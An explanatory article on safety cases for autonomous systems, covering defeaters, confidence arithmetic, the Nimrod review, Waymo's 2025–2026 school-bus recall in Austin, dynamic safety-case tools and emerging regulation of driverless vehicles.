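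A defeater can have its own supporting argument, which other defeaters can attack. Suppose an assessor objects that the test images include too few children, because children are 5% of the people in the images but 15% of the people on the town's crossings. An engineer then finds that the 15% came from a count outside a school at three in the afternoon. If a wider count gives 5%, the objection fails, but if it gives 12%, the objection stands and the company needs more images of children.

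Assurance 2.0 also asks how well each piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. One measure, by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

[P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | ¬*c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | ¬*c*)],

where P(*e* | *c*) is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(*e* | ¬*c*) the chance of seeing it if the claim is false. Imagine two tests for a pedestrian detector.

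| Test | Chance that a safe detector passes | Chance that an unsafe one passes | Weight of a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the open, in clear weather | 99% | 90% | 0.05 |
| Partly hidden people at dusk | 80% | 10% | 0.78 |

A pass in the harder test is much stronger evidence, although good detectors sometimes fail it. An engineer who looked only at the final probability could miss this difference. An engineer who was already 95% sure the detector was safe would still be 95% sure after it passed the easy test, and might attribute that confidence to the test. Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating these weights. They think estimating the chances as low, medium or high is enough to identify weak evidence.

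Waymo also records arguments both for and against the claim that its driverless cars pose no unreasonable risk. The company published this approach in 2023 as *Building a Credible Case for Safety*. One possible counter-argument is that Waymo's crash totals combine many software releases. This is an undercutting defeater, because the totals can be correct without supporting a claim about the newest release. The paper describes the method but not which counter-arguments Waymo's engineers raised or how they answered them, so outsiders cannot judge the safety case from it alone.

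### Confirmation bias

A definition quoted in *Safe AI* (2022) requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". A case can easily be compelling without being valid, especially when its writers want the system released. Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, argued in 2011 that people who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to find evidence that it is. She would have them look for ways it could be unsafe. In 2006 William Greenwell and co-workers catalogued the logical fallacies they had found in real safety arguments, which is some evidence that poor reasoning gets through.

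Defeaters are the best reply because they make looking for faults part of writing the case. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a *countercase*, in which a different team argues that the main claim is false. This team has an easier job because it needs only one strong defeater. External reviewers help too, but they usually arrive towards the end, when changing the system is expensive.

A company can still fill its case with defeaters (objections to the argument) that are easy to answer, and counting them does not prevent this. In one method that Herd and Burton review, engineers who have dealt with three of five defeaters report their confidence as 3/5, which does not mean that they are 60% confident. They could raise the score to 8/10 by adding five trivial defeaters and dismissing them, so who looks for defeaters probably matters more than how many there are.

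### Paperwork and the Nimrod

In September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that competent work on the safety case would have exposed the fire hazard. The people responsible assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, and treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. They left many hazards open or unclassified.

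This criticism is especially damaging because the safety case may have made things worse by reassuring people who might otherwise have asked questions. Haddon-Cave still wanted to reform safety cases instead of abolishing them. He called for shorter documents that the people who operate the aircraft can use, and proposed calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to what could go wrong.

Under the rules of Assurance 2.0, if the engineers had attached each open hazard to the argument as a doubt, the main claim would have stayed unsupported until they dealt with every one. But in any notation, somebody can still mark a hazard as closed without investigating it. Independent assessors can prevent this if they examine a sample of the evidence themselves and have the authority to stop the release.

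### Doubtful numbers

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposals for calculating confidence in an assurance case. Five used Bayesian networks, five used Dempster-Shafer theory or something similar, and two used other methods. Graydon and Holloway slightly changed the inventors' published examples. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, every method could produce implausible results. Subjective logic draws on Dempster-Shafer theory, so its users have reason to run the same kind of check.

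Bloomfield and Rushby reply that the arithmetic is simple if every step is deductive. If the supporting claims are also independent, the confidence in a claim is the product of the confidence in each claim that supports it. Otherwise, engineers can add up the doubts to get a cautious upper limit on the doubt in the claim.

| Confidence in each of 20 claims | Main claim, if they are independent | Cautious limit |
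|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 98% |
| 99% | 82% | 80% |
| 95% | 36% | 0% |

If an engineer is 95% sure of each of 20 claims, the cautious method gives no confidence at all in the conclusion. Such results are plausible but rarely precise, because someone has to choose the 95% figure. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend trying a range of values to find which claims matter most. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) similarly uses subjective logic to trace how confidence in one assumption affects the main claim.

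Even a sound number does not settle the decision. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the misuse of advanced AI models for cyber attacks, and notes that the method sets no thresholds for how much evidence is enough, so practitioners have to choose them for each system.

Burton and Herd (2023) report a significant debate about whether anyone can make a convincing safety argument at all for learned perception functions such as camera-based obstacle detection. The most practical response is to claim less, by restricting the car to low speeds and good weather, adding a different kind of sensor, and arguing for the safety of the whole car instead of the camera.

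### Do safety cases prevent accidents?

There is little direct evidence that assurance cases prevent accidents. David Rinehart, John Knight and Jonathan Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners for a 2017 NASA report. They identified seven claimed benefits of assurance cases and set out the evidence for and against each. Such a study can establish what experienced people believe and why, but not how many accidents assurance cases have prevented.

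Comparing accident rates with and without safety cases would be difficult, because serious accidents are rare and industries usually adopt safety cases as part of a larger reform. Britain required them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988 killed 167 people, but it also moved offshore safety to a different regulator. Even a clear fall in accidents afterwards would not show how much the safety cases had contributed.

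Rushby offers the best theoretical reply, based on conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose that scrutiny of a system's design makes engineers 90% confident that it has no critical faults, and it then runs for 1,000 hours without a failure. Even under the least favourable assumptions about the effect of any faults, the chance that it will run for another 10,000 hours without failure is about 93%. If the engineers had no prior confidence, the chance would be 9% by Littlewood and Strigini's formula. An aircraft maker can therefore start with a small fleet and use each period without failures to justify a longer one.

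Rushby considers this the best explanation of how assurance works, and cites the record of commercial aircraft, which have had no crashes due to faulty software (as opposed to faulty requirements, as with MCAS). That record supports strict development and review. It is weaker evidence for safety cases, because the main guideline for aircraft software prescribes objectives and does not require an explicit argument. The calculation also works only if the 90% confidence is justified, and confidence can be misplaced, as it was among the people responsible for the Nimrod.

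Researchers could test part of the method without waiting for accidents. They could plant known errors in a realistic safety case, such as an incomplete list of hazards or test results from an older version of the software, and ask one group of reviewers to search for defeaters while another reviews the case as usual. If the first group found eight of ten errors and the second found four, this would show that the search finds mistakes that ordinary review misses, but it would not prove that safety cases save lives.

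## Keeping the case valid after release

Whenever a company updates the software but not the safety case, the test results in the case become outdated, even if nobody intends to deceive. The case can also become false because the environment changes or the company finds a new use for the system, such as driving on freeways after years on city streets. Experience can also show that an assumption in the case was wrong from the start.

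Waymo's driverless taxis have had most of these problems since August 2025. The best documented is a fault in how they behave around school buses, because US law requires manufacturers to report defects and the regulator publishes the reports.

### School buses in Austin

Texas law requires drivers to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus displaying its stop signals. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users intend to do. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the software could now treat a car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and drive on while the bus still had its stop arm out. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the prediction method changed.

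| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Most of the fleet gets the August software. |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then passes it. Waymo later identifies this as the first known case. |
| 17 October | The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opens an investigation. |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule. |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars. |
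| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles. |
| 12 January 2026 | Another Waymo car passes a school bus in Austin. |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a second investigation, into whether the recall worked. |

Waymo's field monitoring found the first case, and in October its engineers traced the cause while analysing a rise in the rate of such events. Crash statistics would not have revealed the problem, because none of these passes led to a collision. Even so, 56 days went by between the first known case and the end of the rollout. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week, so it drove about 16 million miles in that time.

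NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a car in Atlanta. Given the mileage, it thought similar incidents had very likely happened before. In December it sent Waymo a long list of questions in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how often each car had met a stopped school bus, how remote staff decide whether a car may proceed, which relevant design changes Waymo had made since March 2020, and which it planned for the next 120 days. An up-to-date safety case would already have contained many of the answers.

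In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter of 20 November, lawyers for the local school district, Austin ISD, wrote that Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. Five of these passes happened after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place, though the rollout lasted until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. In one video, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving in Austin while children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked whether Waymo had done so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall, but Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*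 (2025) reported that the company considered its fixes sufficient and refused to suspend service.

By mid-January the district's count had reached 24, up five in roughly five school weeks, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If the old rate had continued, the expected increase would have been seven or eight, and chance alone would have produced five or fewer about a quarter of the time. The company said it had seen "material improvement", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The district's numbers were too small to confirm or refute this.

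The pass on 12 January had a different cause. According to the preliminary report by federal accident investigators, the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent Waymo's remote staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove on. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the stop.

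So the November fix may have corrected the software fault without making the claim true. The claim, "The car stays stopped until the bus withdraws its stop arm", depended on the predictions and also on a person several states away, whom the fix did not affect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's second investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo had finished the rollout.

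Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is around 20 school weeks, excluding the summer holidays. By the rule of three, 20 weeks without a citation would rule out a rate above 0.15 illegal passes a week in Austin, a tenth of the old rate. This is good evidence of a large improvement, provided the cars met as many buses as before and the districts still caught every pass.

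### A dynamic safety case, step by step

*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli, 2015) proposes a way to keep up with such changes. A *dynamic safety case* is one that engineers keep revising while the system is in use, partly with automatic tools. Keeping it up to date involves four activities: identifying what could undermine confidence in the case, monitoring those threats, analysing how changes affect the argument, and responding.

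For the claim about school buses, the first two activities might produce this table.

| What the claim depends on | What to watch |
|---|---|
| Tests in which the car stayed stopped | Whether the cars still run the tested version |
| The car does not mistake a waiting bus for one it is blocking | How often a car stopped for a school bus concludes that it is in the way |
| The car never moves off to make room while the stop arm is out | Every pass of a bus with its arm out |
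| Remote staff answer questions about buses correctly | The error rate in a random sample of answers |

Each row links the claim to something that can change. When something changes, engineers follow the links up from it and mark every claim they reach as open until somebody has examined it again. If Waymo's engineers had linked the prediction software to the claim about school buses, the August update would have reopened that claim before any car got the new version.

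A computer can follow thousands of links in moments, but people have to identify those links first. An engineer could reasonably have linked the predictions only to claims about collisions, and the trace would then have left out the buses.

Too many links cause a different problem, because a change can then reopen claims it doesn't affect. Nearly everything a car does depends on perception, so a change to the detector may reopen half the case. If an update reopens 200 of a case's 400 claims and each takes two hours to examine, the review takes one person ten weeks. A company with a release every few weeks will be tempted to skip it. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* cites a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that existing methods for tracing changes tend to overestimate what a change affects, and that most of the upkeep is manual, costly and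 prone to error.

Once engineers know which claims are open, they can repeat the tests and analysis, restrict the system's use, or withdraw it. Waymo has restricted its cars' use while working on other faults. It disclosed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. By then every affected car had tighter weather limits and updated maps, although NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still in development.

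A restriction can also come from outside the company. Earlier in 2026, Waymo had limited its freeway driving because its cars could enter closed construction zones and continue at speed, according to NHTSA. In November, California barred the cars from its freeways altogether, and days later Waymo issued two more recalls (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, which suggests that the first response had not fully fixed the problem. The other concerned cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

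### Four attempts to automate the upkeep

In a short 2015 paper with an example from aviation, Denney, Pai and Habli proposed rules that would link a condition, such as a failed assumption, to an action, such as reopening a claim or giving an engineer a task. They described what a tool would need but did not build one.

ENTRUST, which Radu Calinescu and co-workers published in 2018, automatically adds evidence to the assurance case for software that changes its own settings while running. Its two trials used a currency-trading service and a simulated underwater vehicle that chooses its speed and which of its sensors to use. If one of the vehicle's sensors deteriorates, the software uses a probabilistic model to calculate which settings still meet the requirements, switches to the best of them, and adds the calculation to the assurance case. People still write the requirements, the models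 and an argument with blanks for the evidence. The software can fill those blanks, but it cannot detect when the argument needs another branch.

*ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) focuses on the files behind the argument, such as designs, hazard analyses and test results, because engineers usually trace changes in them by hand. Wei and colleagues store the case in a standard machine-readable form and attach checks to its references to these files. Their tools can then test the case and its files together, run mathematical proofs from within the case, and trace a changed file to the claims that rely on it. They applied this method to an autonomous underwater vehicle and built a prototype that evaluates a case with data from the running system. Engineers still have to write the argument, the models and the checks.

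The continuous assurance framework of November 2025 has the most ambitious design of the four. Its developers, at the University of Manchester and the engineering company Amentum, attach machine-readable labels to the claims. A label might set a minimum confidence of 0.95 for a claim, which reopens if confidence falls below that. Another records how much work it would take to replace the evidence, so that engineers can plan what to redo first. After a change, the framework sorts the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.

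Only the pre-release part of the approach exists so far. The example is a robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slows down when radiation passes one threshold and stops at a higher one. A program called PRISM calculates probabilities from a model of the robot, and a plug-in rewrites part of the assurance argument whenever those results change. Engineers have to link the results from a second verification tool by hand.

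| Proposal | What it automates | Tried on | What stays manual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic safety cases (2015) | Nothing yet | An aviation example on paper | Everything, though it proposes rules for updates |
| ENTRUST (2018) | Checking new settings during operation and adding the evidence | A simulated underwater vehicle and a trading service | Requirements, models, structure of the argument |
| ACCESS (2024) | Checking the case and its files, tracing changes, and (as a prototype) evaluation in operation | An underwater vehicle | The argument, the models and the checks |
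| Continuous assurance (2025) | Rewriting arguments when PRISM results change | A nuclear robot scenario | Links to the other verification tool; everything after release is still a design |

In all of these, the automatic part works on models that people have already written. If PRISM calculates that the robot's chance of an aborted patrol has risen from 1% to 4%, a tool can update the argument immediately, but a person has to decide whether 4% is acceptable. If the model leaves out a locked door, the tool will update the argument with a wrong number. None of the trials involved anything like the fault in Austin, which began with a car's prediction of what a bus driver intended to do.

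### Approval in two phases

McDermid, Jia and Habli proposed splitting approval into two stages, because operating data may contradict the models behind an approval. The regulator first allows limited use based on the models, then widens or narrows the permission as data arrive.

Suppose a company's models predict one injury crash per five million miles. The regulator allows the company to run 50 cars for a year, and together they drive two million miles.

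| True crash rate | Expected injury crashes | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| As predicted | 0.4 | 67% |
| Twice as high | 0.8 | 45% |
| Ten times as high | 4 | 2% |

A year without injury crashes nearly rules out a tenfold error. If there is such an error, the limit on the fleet keeps the number of injury crashes to about four. A clean year is only weak evidence against a twofold error, so it may justify 500 cars but not an unlimited number. It provides no evidence about freeways if the cars never used them. A request to use new roads is therefore separate from a request to add cars on the same streets, and it needs its own models and its own first phase.

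Narrowing a deployment is harder than expanding it, because by then the company has customers and investors who expect growth. A two-phase system works only if someone can make the second phase smaller than the first. Austin's school district could ask Waymo to stop at certain hours but had no permit to withdraw. California's motor vehicle department did have one, and it acted after three Waymo cars had driven into closed construction zones and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

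### What the law requires

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless vehicles, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One text is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other is for countries, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own. Adoption does not make either text binding everywhere, and countries in the second group still have to write their text into national law.

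According to UN News (2026), the rules require a safety case and an audited safety management system, and manufacturers must keep monitoring and reporting on performance after release. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that the evidence must come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The rules set no single pass mark, a choice that the law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The lack of a single pass mark gives manufacturers freedom and leaves the authorities with long arguments to assess.

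| Rules | Safety case | Reporting in service | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules for automated driving (adopted June 2026) | Required | Required | Negotiators still had updates and their thresholds on a work list in May 2026 |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A documented safety concept, which authorities assess | Required | The manufacturer must notify the authority, which may extend the approval or order new tests |
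| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The Act sets a safety test and leaves the form of the evidence to regulations | The Act provides for it | The government can vary, suspend or withdraw an authorisation |
| US federal vehicle rules | Not required | Crashes and defects | No approval, so no reapproval |
| US plans for changes to medical AI | Not required by that name | Under the general rules for devices | No new application if the change follows the approved plan |

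At first, in 2022, the EU regulation covered only vehicles built in small series. The British Act requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and makes it an offence to give the authorities false safety information. The government planned to bring the Act fully into force in 2027, with pilot services before that.

The US regulates vehicle safety by responding to failures. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in California in January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. The federal investigation involving school buses also began with an incident. This system lets companies correct faults without waiting for permission, but the regulator sees a company's safety argument only when it has reason to doubt that argument.

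US medical regulation has gone furthest in planning for updates. Since 2022, the law has let a manufacturer submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For software that detects tumours in lung scans, a plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided the new version still detects at least 90% of tumours in a fixed test set. The Food and Drug Administration reviews the plan once instead of reviewing every update. A change outside the plan, such as use on children, generally needs a new application.

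A similar plan for driverless cars would probably help with routine updates, such as new maps. It would have been less certain to catch the August release, because a plan for updates meant to improve predictions might well not have included a test with a school bus.

### Automatic updates and slow regulators

Fast, largely automatic updates are desirable because a known fault stays on the road during any delay. Waymo needed 12 days to install its fix. Waiting another 60 days for approval could have led to about 13 more illegal passes in Austin, at the rate of 1.5 a week. An automatically updated safety case would let a company make such a fix without the safety argument falling months behind the software.

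But Waymo used the same freedom to release the August software. Quick updates fix faults sooner and also create more chances to introduce them, so their net effect depends on how well the company tests each release.

A safety case can also suffer from *argument drift*, in which small, individually reasonable changes add up to a case that nobody would have approved at the start. Suppose a company compares each version only with the one before, and its tests cannot detect a 2% increase in the failure rate. After 50 updates, the rate could be 1.02⁵⁰, or about 2.7, times the original. Medical statisticians know the same problem from drug trials in which a new drug can pass even if it is slightly worse than the last. Comparing every version with the first approved one prevents most of this drift, as long as the original tests still represent conditions on the road.

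Automatic testing adds a selection problem. If an unsafe version has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and a tool tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Similarly, a tool that keeps rewriting the argument until every check succeeds could unintentionally select an unsound argument that passes by luck. A reviewer might then trust the resulting document because it is consistent and current.

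Regulators are not equipped to review every release. NHTSA opened its investigation into Waymo's fix 354 days after the rollout ended. Ten companies releasing every fortnight would produce 260 new versions a year, each with a case that may run to hundreds of claims. The new UN rules don't yet settle how in-service monitoring will work in practice, which was also on the negotiators' list of unfinished work, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) but called them a beginning, not a definitive validation of the technology.

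The most workable compromise is to let software reopen a claim or tighten an operating limit on its own, but require a person to approve any change that closes a claim or loosens a limit. The Manchester framework partly does this, since it allows automation for low-impact claims and keeps people in charge of high-stakes ones. Regulators could then concentrate on the loosened limits and a random sample of the other changes.

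Restrictions can also increase risk. If Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, taking them off the road at school times may put their passengers into more dangerous cars. Waymo used a version of this argument in its statement about Austin, citing twelve times fewer crashes with injured pedestrians than human benchmarks. But that figure covers all the fleet's driving, while the district had asked about the few seconds in which a child steps off a bus.
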